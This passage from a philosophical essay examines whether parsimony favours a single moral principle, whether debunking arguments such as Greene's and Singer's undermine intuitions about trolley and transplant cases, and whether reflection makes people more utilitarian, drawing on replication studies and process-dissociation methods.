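McIntyre (2026), in *Parsimony and Overfitting*, turns this into the general objection that parsimony protects scientists against noise, but unreliable intuitions typically result from systematic bias, which parsimony does not reduce. *The Material Theory of Induction* likewise holds that the statistical methods solve the specific problem of finding a relationship hidden by random noise and do not establish a universal principle of parsimony. Some errors in moral judgment are probably random, such as misreading a complicated case, and penalizing extra parameters would help with those. It would not help with a prejudice that everyone shares, because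 simple and complex theories would both have to fit the same distorted judgments.

Powers recognizes that scientific safeguards are hard to apply in ethics. Scientists can build a model from part of their data and test how well it predicts the rest. Moral philosophers have no obvious way to decide which judgments to hold back for testing, and may not have enough good ones to spare. Powers also uses simplicity only to choose between models that are otherwise equally good. Powers mainly proposes giving priority to cases that a simple rule can generate, such as "harming one person would save many." Switch and Footbridge both fit that rule, but Kamm's tractor cases may not.

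This is sensible advice for someone who wants a rough guide to action. But as Powers says, anyone looking for moral laws without exceptions has to account for the tractor cases too. Weinberg (2016), in *Experimental Philosophy, Noisy Intuitions, and Messy Inferences*, argues that we cannot judge whether intuitions are good enough evidence without asking which theories they are supposed to support and by what inferences. Someone whose judgments are mistaken one time in ten has plenty of evidence that killing is usually wrong, but much less for deciding between two elaborate principles that disagree only about tractors.

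### Huemer and Bradley on parsimony

Huemer doubts that the reasons for parsimony in science carry over to philosophy. His test cases are physicalism, which holds that mental states depend entirely on physical ones, and nominalism, which denies that properties exist in addition to the things that have them. Both are supposed to be simpler than their rivals. He considers four reasons why simplicity might count in a theory's favor in science and concludes that none of them supports either view. The philosopher Darren Bradley replied in 2018 that three of the four can apply in philosophy.

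Huemer and Bradley both doubt the argument from the success of science. Scientists have done well by preferring simple theories, but Huemer points out that philosophy has no comparable record. He also suspects that the argument is circular, since we may need to rely on simplicity to show that science has found the truth. Bradley agrees that it is circular and sets it aside.

Huemer and Bradley disagree about the likelihood account. Huemer argues that physicalism is at no more risk of conflicting with the evidence than dualism, the view that the mind is not wholly physical. Physicalists can adjust their theory to fit whatever connections scientists find between brain states and mental states. Bradley answers that they could not so easily fit the discovery that some physical events have no physical cause, which many dualists would expect. If all physical events turn out to have physical causes,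 that supports physicalism, because the opposite finding was a risk for physicalism but not for dualism. Huemer had replied to a similar argument that physicalists could always posit an unknown physical cause, and that scientists have not yet explained everything in the brain. Bradley thinks neither point matters, because physicalism only has to make the evidence more probable than dualism does, and because the dispute is about whether such evidence would support physicalism, not whether anyone has found it.

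Another reason for favoring simple theories is that there are fewer of them. If we divide the probability equally between simple theories as a group and complex theories as a group, each simple theory gets a larger share than each complex one. Huemer objects that this fails for theories of mind, because there are three theories with one basic kind of substance (physical, mental or neutral) and only one with two. Bradley replies that three possible substances can also form three pairs, and that we should consider substances nobody has thought of yet. Four substances can form six pairs, so if one-substance and two-substance theories each get half the probability, each one-substance theory gets 1/8 and each two-substance theory gets 1/12.

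The remaining reason is that there is no limit to how complex a theory can be. Probabilities must add up to one, so they must approach zero as theories become more complex. Huemer thinks this is irrelevant to physicalism and dualism, since they are two of only a few possible answers to how mind and body are related. Bradley sees them as the first steps in an endless series of theories with one, two, three or more kinds of substance. Bradley seems right that nothing about philosophy as such rules out these arguments. But the argument from unlimited complexity is weak wherever it applies because, as Huemer notes, it shows only that very complex theories must eventually become improbable, and a theory with two or five principles might still be more probable than a theory with one.

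Huemer and Bradley both argue mainly about what exists, so neither settles whether morality has one basic principle or several. Huemer's conclusion concerns ontological parsimony, which utilitarians do not need to claim. His likelihood account is more relevant, but it does not clearly help them, because a simple theory gains extra support only from data that it fits. Utilitarianism has definite implications for Transplant and Footbridge, which people's judgments could contradict, and the usual verdict on Transplant counts against it. But a pluralist view that leaves the balance of duties to judgment gains little support from fitting the verdicts people actually give, because it can fit almost any verdict.

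We can apply Bradley's argument about numbers to duties. Suppose there are ten candidates for basic duties. They yield ten theories with one duty and 252 with five. If it is equally likely that there is one basic duty and that there are five, each one-duty theory is about 25 times as probable as each five-duty theory. Someone who had to bet on a single complete theory should choose a simple one. But she would still have no reason to think that there is one basic duty rather than five, since we assumed that these were equally likely.

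Lange (2022), in *How Simplicity Can be a Virtue in Philosophical Theory-Choice*, objects that Huemer considered too narrow a range of philosophy. Some philosophers try to state the norms behind a practice, such as claiming to know something, instead of asking what exists. They reasonably look for one condition that explains a group of problem cases before proposing a separate condition for each. Moral theory often resembles this work, so Lange's argument is closer to ethics than Huemer's or Bradley's. But Lange denies that simplicity always counts in a theory's favor. In the social sciences, a very simple hypothesis can be implausible because experience suggests that several factors are usually at work. A pluralist can say the same about morality, and the monist then needs a reason to expect a single source.

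### One explanation for many duties

Zhao offers such a reason by comparing moral principles to causes. If two students hand in identical essays, they probably worked together, because the match would be an enormous coincidence if they had worked separately. Similarly, injuring people, breaking promises and failing to return kindness all seem wrong. A pluralist explains this with several unrelated duties. A monist might say that these acts are all wrong because they typically cause suffering.

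Suppose we did not yet know which acts were wrong. If there are n possible duties and each might or might not be genuine, pluralism allows 2<sup>n</sup> combinations. If a single feature makes acts wrong and there are m candidates for it, monism allows only m. With ten possible duties and twenty candidate features, and with the possibilities within each hypothesis equally likely, the actual combination has a probability of 1/1,024 on pluralism and 1/20 on monism. On these illustrative figures, pluralism would have to start out about 51 times as plausible as monism to remain more probable.

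The calculation depends on treating each duty as if it were decided by a coin toss. If it is self-evident that injury is wrong, as Ross thought, then its wrongness is equally certain on both hypotheses and doesn't favor either. The argument also works only if the list of candidate features is short. If combinations such as "being an injury or a broken promise" count as features, there is a feature for every possible set of wrong acts. Then m is at least 2<sup>n</sup>, and monism loses its advantage. The monist can exclude artificial features, but must then defend the claim that causing suffering is a more natural starting point for morality than breaking a promise.

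Zhao also drops the assumption that both hypotheses fit our judgments equally well. The choice then depends on how much simplicity raises a theory's probability, how simple we expected morality to be, and how much we trust our judgments about cases. Someone who trusts those judgments very little can more easily accept a simple theory that contradicts many of them. But Brandt's objection then applies, because judgments that unreliable also provide little support for a theory they agree with. The choice would rest mostly on our prior expectations.

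### The dispute over monism

Some pluralists, including Susan Wolf, Alan Thomas and Joel Kupperman, suspect that philosophers who want a single principle crave simplicity or are imitating natural science. Brand-Ballard (2007), in *Why One Basic Principle?*, answers on behalf of Brad Hooker, who derives the familiar duties from a form of *rule consequentialism*. On this view, an act is wrong if it violates the code of rules whose general acceptance would have the best results. Hooker argues that the theory fits our considered judgments about duties and explains them.

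Thomas thinks it would be a surprising coincidence if all our ethical beliefs came from one principle, and reports that Hooker accepts that it would be surprising. On the likelihood account, this can help Hooker's case, because a theory gains the most support when it correctly implies something that would otherwise be unlikely. But the match between his principle and our beliefs supports the theory less to the extent that he chose the principle's details to produce it. For example, he gives some extra weight to the interests of the worst-off, which makes the theory fit common convictions about fairness better than a simple total of well-being would.

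Brand-Ballard's own defense is more practical. People sometimes have to decide whether their basic duties support a further duty that is not on the list, such as a duty to keep promises to people who have since died. A pluralist has to weigh several basic duties, while Hooker can ask whether a code with such a rule would have better results. Pluralists claim a similar advantage over particularists, who do without principles, when they say that principles guide us in new cases. Brand-Ballard concludes that pluralists therefore cannot easily dismiss the monist's advantage as a mere taste for simplicity.

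This is a fair reply to the charge that monists have no good motive, but it does not show that monism is true. Zhao points out that a theory's ease of use does not even partly justify believing that one may kill one person to save five. Hooker's principle may also be hard to apply, since few people can predict how well a whole moral code would work.

Brand-Ballard does suggest how the practical advantage might become evidence. Scientists trust general principles about things they cannot observe, and the philosopher of science Philip Kitcher thinks it would be odd if those principles stopped working exactly at the limits of human eyesight or instruments. Likewise, perhaps a principle that accounts for our clear duties is also reliable in hard cases. The comparison works if a case is hard only because we are badly placed to judge it, but not if it is hard because it involves something that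 the clear cases did not, such as the claims of the dead.

Accepting a single moral principle also does not have to mean overriding intuitions. Brand-Ballard stresses that Hooker, unlike many monists, does not ask people to abandon their considered convictions for the sake of his theory. A code that let surgeons kill patients for their organs would make people afraid of hospitals, so Hooker's rule consequentialism probably forbids the operation in Transplant. Someone could therefore accept all of Brand-Ballard's arguments for a single principle and still think the surgeon would be wrong to operate.

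## Do debunking arguments discredit intuitions about cases more than principles?

Utilitarians often use *debunking arguments* to weaken people's trust in their judgments about cases. The premises of such an argument are that a judgment has a certain cause and that this cause has no connection to whether the judgment is true. The conclusion is that the judgment loses its support. For example, someone who believes it is 20 degrees outside because her thermometer reads 20 should stop relying on the reading when she learns that the needle is stuck.

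A debunking argument can remove the support an intuition gives a moral judgment, but it does not show that the judgment is false. Suppose a person initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it would be wrong for the surgeon in Transplant to operate. If she is four times as likely to recoil from a wrong act as from a permissible one, her recoil should raise her confidence that operating is wrong to 80 percent. If she then learns that she would have recoiled whether or not it was wrong, her confidence should return to 50 percent, and she will need other considerations to settle the question.

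Utilitarians hope to defend their view by appealing to the principle of impartial benevolence, which is roughly the principle that everyone's good matters equally and that we should promote it. A debunking argument therefore helps them only if it discredits intuitions about cases without also discrediting this principle. If it discredited both, people would be less sure of both and no closer to utilitarianism.

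### Greene's brain scans

The best-known evidence about what causes people's verdicts on trolley cases comes from neuroscience. In *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment*, Greene and four colleagues (2001) reported two experiments. They suspected that people judge pushing a man to his death differently from throwing a switch because the thought of pushing him arouses more emotion.

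In each experiment, nine undergraduates read 60 dilemmas while a scanner tracked the oxygen in their blood, a sign of brain activity. They pressed a button to judge a proposed action "appropriate" or "inappropriate." Some dilemmas were not moral, such as whether to travel by bus or train. Two coders classified a moral dilemma as *personal* if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people, other than by deflecting an existing threat onto someone else. Footbridge and a version of Transplant were personal. The *impersonal* dilemmas included a trolley case with a switch and a case about keeping the money from a lost wallet. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, points out that the trolley case made the participant the driver, whom many philosophers judge differently from a bystander.

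When participants considered the personal dilemmas, brain areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion were more active than during the other dilemmas, and some areas linked to working memory were less active. In the second experiment, which also timed the answers, participants took an average of 6.8 seconds to answer "appropriate" to a personal dilemma and 5.0 seconds to answer "inappropriate". Greene's group inferred that people who approved of the harmful act had to overcome an emotional reaction first. They found no significant difference of this kind for the other dilemmas.

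*A reanalysis of the personal/impersonal distinction in moral psychology research* (McGuire, Langdon and colleagues, 2009) found that the delay was an artifact of a small number of the dilemmas. In one such dilemma, a young architect considers pushing his unpleasant boss off a building to get him out of his life. Almost everyone quickly rejects this, and utilitarians have no reason to disagree.

An invented example shows how such cases distort the average. Ten people answer a hard dilemma and an easy one. On the hard one, five approve and five disapprove, and everyone takes 7 seconds. On the easy one, all ten disapprove, each in 3 seconds. Approving answers then average 7 seconds and disapproving answers about 4.3, even though both took equally long on the hard dilemma.

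There was also a problem with how the coders sorted the dilemmas. Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify them. A majority saw a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 26 percent of the personal dilemmas and 45 percent of the impersonal ones. For example, in Frances Kamm's Lazy Susan case, five people sit on a giant turntable in a trolley's path, and pushing it will swing them to safety but ram it into a bystander, who will die. This is a personal dilemma by the coders' criteria, but Kamm thinks it is permissible to push. Greene and his colleagues had called their criteria a "first cut," and Greene later agreed that they do not work.

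### The dual-process theory

Greene (2009), in *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, accepted that the reaction times did not support his theory, but argued that other evidence did. According to his *dual-process theory*, automatic emotional responses drive characteristically deontological judgments, such as disapproval of pushing the man, and compete with the controlled, deliberate thinking that drives characteristically utilitarian judgments. The theory does not depend on how the coders sorted the dilemmas, because it does not specify which features of Footbridge trigger the emotional response.

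The later studies compared different answers to the same hard dilemmas. Greene, Nystrom and colleagues' *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* linked utilitarian answers to greater activity in a brain region associated with deliberate control. In another study, people answered while doing a second mental task, which slowed their utilitarian answers but not their deontological ones. A third found that patients with damage to a brain region important for emotion gave about five times as many utilitarian answers as other people.

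Each of these results has a weakness. The theory also predicts that the second task should make utilitarian answers rarer, but Berker notes that it did not. Critics of the patient study pointed out that the patients' injuries extended into a region associated with deliberate thinking. Greene's follow-up imaging found that activity in one of the emotional areas predicted utilitarian answers to personal dilemmas. Greene suggests that utilitarian judgments involve a milder kind of emotion, which works as a currency for weighing costs and benefits rather than as an alarm. Berker finds no evidence for this apart from Greene's introspection, though he agrees that something like the dual-process theory may well be true. Even if it is, that would not show whether the deliberate process gets closer to the moral truth.

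### Singer on Footbridge

Greene's 2001 paper did not claim to show that any judgment was right or wrong. Singer went further in *Ethics and Intuitions* (2005). He argued that for most of evolutionary history, people lived in small groups and could kill one another only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling. Natural selection gave them strong, immediate reactions to this kind of violence. Killing with a railway switch has been possible for only a century or two, which is too short a time for selection to have produced a reaction to it. Singer argued that it does not matter morally whether a way of killing was available a million years ago. He concluded that there is very probably no morally relevant difference between the two cases, and that one should push the man.

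Singer also thought attempts to justify the usual verdicts had gone badly. For example, many people say pushing the man is wrong because it uses him as a means. But in another trolley case, the side track loops back toward the five, and the trolley will stop only because it hits a large man lying on the loop. Diverting it uses him as a means too, yet most people approve. After decades of such counterexamples, Singer suspected that the verdicts had a cause but no justification for philosophers to find.

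Singer did not extend this suspicion to the judgment that five deaths are worse than one, which he thought might be a "rational intuition," like the axioms that the Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick considered self-evident. Evolution explains why people care about their relatives and about those who return favors, but Singer did not see how it could produce concern for humanity as such. He also cited the longer reaction times as a sign that people who would push the man had used reasoning to overcome their emotions. That evidence no longer holds up, but the evolutionary argument does not depend on it.

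### Berker's objection

Berker argues that the neuroscience contributes nothing to this moral conclusion. Showing that emotion causes the verdict on Footbridge does not discredit it, because emotions may help people notice what matters. We also can't call the reaction a crude shortcut to the right answer unless we already know what the right answer is. An appeal to evolution alone would also discredit the abilities people use to compare numbers of deaths and to do mathematics and science, since evolution presumably shaped those too.

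Berker thinks the best version of the argument is that deontological intuitions respond to something morally irrelevant, namely how up close and personal the harm is. But brain scans can't show that this is irrelevant. Greene and Singer have to rely on a moral intuition to say so, and their argument would be just as strong if the reaction involved no emotion. A deontologist can likewise argue that utilitarian judgments are unreliable because they ignore something relevant, such as the difference between a person losing out for his own later benefit and losing out for someone else's.

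Berker is right about the brain scans, but other experiments could matter more. If psychologists found that a verdict depends on a feature that almost everyone considers irrelevant, the moral premise would be uncontroversial and the discovery would help support the argument against the verdict. In a later study, Greene and his colleagues reported that people object to killings like the one in Footbridge when the agent intends the harm and also uses *personal force*, meaning force from his own muscles. Few deontologists think that personal force matters morally in itself.

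Berker replies that the study did not test obvious alternatives, such as making the man jump by threatening him with a knife or tricking him into stepping backward. Participants who doubted that the killing was certain to save the five were also more likely to condemn it, which suggests that people may be reacting to recklessness, as Chappell proposes. Even if personal force has some influence, intention does too, and many deontologists think intention matters. The finding would then discredit only part of the reaction. In the earlier example, the recoil might be only twice as likely in response to a wrong act as to one that isn't wrong, instead of four times as likely, which would lower the person's confidence from 80 percent to 67 percent.

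### Does benevolence survive?

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer later defended the premise that debunking spares the utilitarian's principle. Sidgwick had derived that principle from two axioms. The first is that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good is no more important than another's. The second is that a rational being should aim at good in general, not just some part of it. From these he inferred his *principle of benevolence*, that each of us should care about another person's good as much as our own, unless the other person's good is smaller, or harder to know or achieve.

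De Lazari-Radek and Singer hold that an intuition deserves trust if it seems self-evident after careful reflection, if other careful thinkers have reached it independently, and if no process unconnected to truth plausibly explains it. They argue that the principle of benevolence meets all three conditions. Thinkers in different periods and traditions have proposed versions of it, and natural selection should have worked against it, because creatures that helped strangers as readily as their own children would have left fewer descendants. They suggest that people can grasp the principle because they evolved a general capacity to reason, which helped their ancestors survive but also lets people discover truths that have no survival value, such as those of advanced mathematics.

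De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the same argument to address a problem that had troubled Sidgwick. He thought it rational to promote everyone's good, but it seemed just as rational to put one's own good first. They answer that benevolence should prevail because evolution readily explains the appeal of egoism but does not explain the appeal of benevolence.

This is a strong case that natural selection did not directly produce impartial concern, but impartial concern could still have another cause that does not track truth. Singer himself says that many people's intuitions about abortion and euthanasia come from two thousand years of Christianity. Tersman suggests that Singer's rational intuitions may have a similar explanation, and Christianity also taught people to love their neighbors as themselves. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can point to versions of the principle outside Christianity. But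 condemnation of killing the innocent is at least as widespread, so this kind of agreement also supports the verdict on the surgeon.

Kahane raises a different difficulty. The principle of benevolence does not specify what anyone's good consists of. Utilitarians usually say that pain is bad and pleasure is good, but few beliefs are easier to explain by evolution, since animals that did not mind injury would soon have died out. If an evolutionary explanation is enough to discredit a belief, then these beliefs are discredited too, and the principle of benevolence leaves us with no good to promote.

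A utilitarian can reply that we know pain is bad because we feel it, however we came to feel it. This is partly right, because someone in agony doesn't need a theory to learn that agony is bad for her. But feeling pain doesn't show her that other people have a reason to prevent it, or that only pain and pleasure affect how well a life goes. Those claims depend on further intuitions, which the experience of pain doesn't protect from debunking.

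### Street's challenge to realism

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks the danger extends to every value if moral realism is true. *Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. Natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. If this influence had nothing to do with moral truth, people's values could be mostly correct only by a remarkable coincidence. A realist might answer that evolution favored people who could detect moral truths. Street considers this a worse scientific explanation than a simpler one, that people who cared for their children left more descendants, whether or not they had a duty to care for them.

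Reflection does not obviously help, because people have to evaluate some of their values using others, which evolution has also influenced. Street concludes that we should give up realism rather than our values. In her view, what is valuable for a person depends on what follows from that person's own evaluative attitudes. Richard Joyce uses a related argument to conclude that moral judgments are unjustified altogether. Berker disputes both arguments.

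De Lazari-Radek and Singer would answer Street that reason can reach at least some truths that natural selection did not favor believing. But if reason can support benevolence in this way, it is hard to see why it could not also support principles that utilitarians reject. Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means does not look like an adaptation either, since a creature that exploited strangers whenever it benefited from doing so might have reproduced successfully.

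Street's conclusion does not help the utilitarian either. If morality depends on a person's own attitudes, there is no independent truth that the person's intuitions could fail to track, so their evolutionary origin does not discredit them. Someone may still revise her verdict on the surgeon to make it consistent with her other values, but she no longer has a reason to treat it as unreliable. Kahane argues that selective debunking in general presupposes some form of realism, and that once realism is assumed, it is hard to stop the argument from undermining other moral beliefs too.

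### Absorbing the finding

Singer takes the debunking argument to count against the method of reflective equilibrium itself. He writes that there is little point in constructing a theory to match judgments that come from evolved reactions. Tersman replies that wide equilibrium already lets a person discount such judgments, and this seems correct. Singer accepts that this is possible but thinks it makes the method "close to vacuous," because the judgments a theory has to match become so changeable that they hardly constrain it.

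Tedesco (2011), in *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism*, proposes a middle course in which intuitions keep a modest role but must withstand scrutiny. He applies it to a case in which Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die without one of them. Many people say that morality would ask too much of Joe if it required him to donate. David Sobel points out that if morality lets Joe refuse, Sally loses her life, which is a far greater loss than a kidney. The objection therefore assumes that the losses morality requires people to bear matter more than the losses it allows them to suffer.

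Tedesco asks whether this distinction needs a justification. Brad Hooker lets some convictions count from the start because he considers them credible in themselves. Shelly Kagan, a consequentialist, rejects "dangling distinctions," meaning distinctions that nothing further supports. Tedesco thinks Greene's findings favor Kagan, since intuitions that may be evolutionary residue should need independent support.

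That goes beyond the evidence, because Greene compared personal and impersonal harm, and his results do not explain why people distinguish between requiring a sacrifice and allowing a loss. A general policy of scrutiny would also apply to the utilitarian's principles. Hooker and Kagan both accept that explanations have to end somewhere, so some claims will always lack a further explanation, and the principle that everyone's good matters equally is probably one of them. But wide equilibrium doesn't become vacuous if it requires specific evidence against specific intuitions. We would then discount a reaction that depends on muscular force and keep a verdict for which nobody has found a suspect cause.

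### Huemer's revisionary intuitionism

Huemer sorts intuitions in roughly this way. He thinks that people know objective moral truths through intuitions, which he describes as how things seem after reflection but before any argument. In *Revisionary Intuitionism*, he accepts that intuitions are suspect when they conflict with one another or when culture, biology or personal interest explains them. For example, most people think it seriously wrong to let a child drown in a shallow pond but not seriously wrong to give nothing to charities that save lives. Singer and Peter Unger argue that people judge the cases differently only because the drowning child is more conspicuous. Most people also think that conspicuousness is morally irrelevant, so they must give up at least one of these intuitions.

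Huemer explains why an evolutionary origin can discredit an intuition, even though eyes also evolved and people rightly trust them. Seeming to see tigers was useful to our ancestors only because tigers were usually there. But believing that parents have special duties to their children would have been useful even if no such duties existed.

The intuitions Huemer trusts most are formal. Examples are that "better than" is transitive, that two things alike in all relevant respects have the same value, and that if it is wrong to do one thing and wrong to do another, it is wrong to do both. These principles do not evaluate anything by themselves, so he thinks it implausible that they are biases produced by culture, natural selection or self-interest. They also fit together well.

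They can nevertheless have controversial implications. In one of Huemer's cases, someone cannot stop a machine that is torturing two prisoners, Ann and Bob, but can turn two dials. The first dial adds 1 unit to Ann's pain and takes 2 units from Bob's, and the second does the reverse. A deontologist who forbids harming one person to help another seems to forbid turning either dial. But turning both leaves each prisoner with 1 unit less pain, which the deontologist can hardly forbid. This view is therefore hard to reconcile with the principle that two wrong acts cannot add up to a permissible one.

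The deontologist can answer with a medical example. Two drugs are each fatal alone but cure the patient when a doctor gives both. Giving the first is right if the doctor will also give the second, and wrong otherwise. In the same way, the deontologist can say that turning the first dial is wrong only if the second stays where it is. Huemer's principle may then be true without refuting her view. A formal principle can seem obvious because people think first of ordinary cases, in which one act does not affect whether another is wrong. This is a reason to distrust the intuition behind the principle, though it has nothing to do with evolution.

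Huemer thinks the most reasonable case for utilitarianism starts from these highly reliable intuitions. On this argument, utilitarianism fits all of them, while its main rivals conflict with some and depend more on intuitions that biology or culture can explain. He considers this argument much better than dismissing intuitions altogether, and says that on some days he feels sympathetic to it, until he remembers the surgeon case. Anyone who accepts his method can weigh a strong intuition about a case against a theory, even one that fits all the formal principles.

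The verdict on the surgeon also does fairly well on Huemer's own tests. Self-interest does not explain it, because someone who does not know which of the six people she will be has five chances in six of needing an organ. Evolution may explain some of the horror at cutting up a healthy man, but it does not yet explain the whole judgment, including the importance people attach to his refusal.

### What selective debunking has to show

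Debunking arguments can discredit some principles as well as some intuitions about cases. Singer's evolutionary explanation covers the principles that parents should favor their own children and that wrongdoers deserve to suffer, and it traces the second to the usefulness of punishing those who do not return favors. His argument does not discredit the intuition that one may divert the trolley in Switch, even though that intuition is about a case.

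Abstract principles can also seem to have no cause simply because psychologists have studied them less. Singer cites the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who asked people about a brother and sister who have sex once, in secret and with contraception, and are glad they did. Most people condemn them and keep doing so after withdrawing every reason they offered. Singer takes this to show that the intuition produces the judgment and the reasons come afterward. But a utilitarian asked why everyone's good matters equally will also run out of reasons, so if running out of reasons counts against the intuition about incest, it also counts against the utilitarian's principle.

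To discredit the verdict on Transplant, the utilitarian must explain it without appealing to anything morally relevant. Greene and Singer have at best part of such an explanation for Footbridge, and it does not easily extend to Transplant. A surgeon who programmed a machine to operate would use no muscular force on the young man, but it is hard to believe that most people would then approve. If people object because the young man refused, calling their objection an evolved reaction does not show that his refusal is morally irrelevant.

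Utilitarians must also defend every claim their theory needs against debunking. De Lazari-Radek and Singer give a good reason to think that natural selection does not directly explain impartiality, and this is the most successful part of the case. Experience can support the judgment that pain is bad. But neither point supports the claim that we may promote the good by any effective means. Deontologists can reject that claim while accepting that everyone matters equally, so if they are wrong to reject it, the reason is not an evolved bias against impartial concern.

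## Do people become more utilitarian when they reflect?

Greene's dual-process theory links utilitarian verdicts on trolley cases to deliberate thinking, so people who think harder about such cases should give more utilitarian answers. Psychologists have tested this prediction with small interventions, such as a puzzle, two extra minutes or a semester of lectures. They can't give people full information, faultless reasoning and unlimited time, so the experiments show at most whether small steps toward idealized reflection move people toward utilitarianism. Even a reliable shift might not continue with further reflection, because someone persuaded by an argument may later find a good objection to it.

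### Puzzles before dilemmas

The *Cognitive Reflection Test* consists of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. In an experiment published in 2012, Paxton, Ungar and Greene gave this test to some participants before three moral dilemmas and to others afterward. They expected that doing the puzzles first would make people reflect more on the dilemmas. One dilemma was a version of Footbridge. In the others, a mother can save a group hiding from soldiers only by smothering her crying baby, and a submarine captain can save his crew from suffocating only by shooting a dying crewman.

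*Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene (2012, Cognitive Science)* (Pereira, 2024) reports that people who took the test first found the sacrifices more acceptable. On a scale from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable), their average rating was 3.77, compared with 3.25 for the others, a moderate difference of 0.43 standard deviations. Among those who took the test first, people who solved more puzzles also found the sacrifices more acceptable, with a correlation of 0.39, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. But the statistics imply that the study had only about 92 participants, and a study of that size would detect a difference of 0.43 standard deviations only about half the time.

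Most attempts to repeat the experiment have failed. A 2019 student replication with about 84 people found averages of 3.54 for those who took the test first and 3.66 for the others. Attie and Knobe, with about 300 people, found averages of 3.19 and 2.99, a difference of about 0.13 standard deviations that could easily be due to chance. Paxton and colleagues found the effect again in 2014 with the dilemma from *Sophie's Choice*, in which a mother must choose one of her children to die or lose both, but the test Pereira reports for that study covers only about 17 people.

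Pereira then recruited 241 people and replaced most of the familiar puzzles with trick questions, such as how many months have 28 days (all of them). *Intellectually Rigorous but Morally Tolerant* (Gouiran and Cova, 2024) cites this attempt as part of the evidence that the effect is hard to replicate. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an atlas of replication studies, lists two replications of the 2012 paper, both as failures. Gouiran and Cova suggest that such tasks may not make people reflect. If so, the failed replications provide little evidence about the effects of reflection, and the original experiment no longer provides any.

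Paxton, Ungar and Greene also tested whether people respond to arguments. Participants read about consensual sex between adult siblings, the kind of case Haidt had used, along with a strong or a weak argument that it was acceptable. The strong argument was more persuasive, but only when people had extra time to think. *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment* (2022) describes two larger replications with Czech students, who had either two minutes or no time to consider the argument. In the replication with 347 students, neither the time nor the strength of the argument made a difference. In the one with 717, the strong argument had a very small effect, whether or not students had the extra time.

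### Permitting a sacrifice and requiring it

Correlations between people's thinking style and their verdicts have held up better than the experiments. In many studies, people who do well on reflection tests are more likely to accept sacrificing one person to save several. But most of the researchers asked only whether the sacrifice was acceptable, whereas utilitarians think it is required.

*Are thoughtful people more utilitarian?* (2015) found in two studies that the difference matters. According to Gouiran and Cova, people with high reflection scores were somewhat more likely to call the sacrifice permissible but optional, with correlations of 0.17 and 0.29. Their scores did not predict the full utilitarian answer, that the sacrifice is both permissible and required (−0.03 and −0.13), or their own willingness to carry it out (0.04). Data from Piazza and Sousa show a similar pattern. People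 who gave more of the tempting wrong answers were more likely to say that acts such as lying and torture are never permissible, but reflection scores were essentially uncorrelated with calling such acts obligatory when they do more good than harm.

Landy and Royzman suggest the pattern arises because reflective people notice more considerations on both sides and so are slower to condemn. Gouiran and Cova think this explanation is incomplete. Reflective people are also less likely to condemn someone who keeps his fortune instead of giving most of it to charity. Most people already find that acceptable, so noticing more considerations should make some of them doubt it. The finding is also a problem for the view that reflection leads to utilitarianism, since utilitarians usually demand large sacrifices from the rich.

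Gouiran and Cova suggest that reflective people are more lenient in general. They wrote short stories about minor but clear wrongs, tested them on 192 people, and then ran two more studies with 455 and 428 people. More reflective participants judged the minor wrongs less harshly, and this leniency partly accounted, statistically, for their greater acceptance of sacrifices. The evidence is correlational, so it does not prove that leniency causes people to accept sacrifices. But leniency could plausibly explain why people might approve of pushing the man without being utilitarians.

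Other evidence separates these verdicts from utilitarianism. *Switching Away from Utilitarianism* found that people do not accept sacrificing one life to save one other, though utilitarianism permits either choice because the outcomes are equally good. *On the Wrong Track* points out that nearly everyone who approves of pushing the man makes deontological judgments in other contexts. Even if approving of the push takes effort, that effort need not consist of utilitarian reasoning.

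### Separating outcomes from harm

*Hunger Bias or Gut Instinct?* explains another limitation of ordinary dilemmas. When someone accepts a sacrifice, we can't tell whether she cares more about saving lives or is less averse to harming people. A method called *process dissociation* measures the two tendencies separately.

The researcher uses two versions of each dilemma. In one, the harm leads to a better outcome overall, such as when pushing a man saves five lives. In the other, it does not, such as when pushing him only spares five people a bruise. The researcher records how often the person rejects the harm in each version.

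The method assumes that concern for outcomes determines a person's answer with probability U. When it does not, aversion to harm determines the answer with probability D. If neither does, she accepts the harm. When the harm would not improve the outcome, either tendency leads her to reject it, so she rejects it with probability U + (1 − U)D. When the harm would improve it, only aversion leads her to reject the harm, so the probability is (1 − U)D. Subtracting the second probability from the first gives U, and dividing the second by 1 − U gives D.

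Suppose one person rejects the pointless harms 90 percent of the time and the useful harms 50 percent of the time. Her U is 0.40 and her D is 0.50/0.60, or about 0.83. Another person rejects them 60 and 50 percent of the time, respectively, so his U is 0.10 and his D is about 0.56. A standard test would give them the same score because each accepts half of the useful harms, but she cares more than he does about both outcomes and harm. If reflection made him more like her, the standard test would show no change.

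Byrd and Conway (2019), in *Not all who ponder count costs*, applied the method in two studies. People who did well on arithmetic reflection problems showed more concern for outcomes but no more aversion to harm, possibly because people who are good with numbers pay more attention to the numbers in a dilemma. People who did well on logical reflection problems showed more of both. In one such problem, people judge whether "roses are flowers" follows from "all flowers need water" and "roses need water." (It does not, though the conclusion is true.) An idealized thinker would be good at both arithmetic and logic, so these results do not indicate which tendency would prevail in her.

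These are correlations between people's abilities and their verdicts. In *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023) instead changed how people reflected. In their first experiment, 165 people judged 48 dilemmas. The researchers asked half the participants to think carefully about reasons that would justify their answers, and the other half to go with their gut reactions. The dilemmas varied in whether acting would do more good than harm and whether a moral norm forbade or required the act. This let the researchers estimate sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to norms and a general preference for doing nothing.

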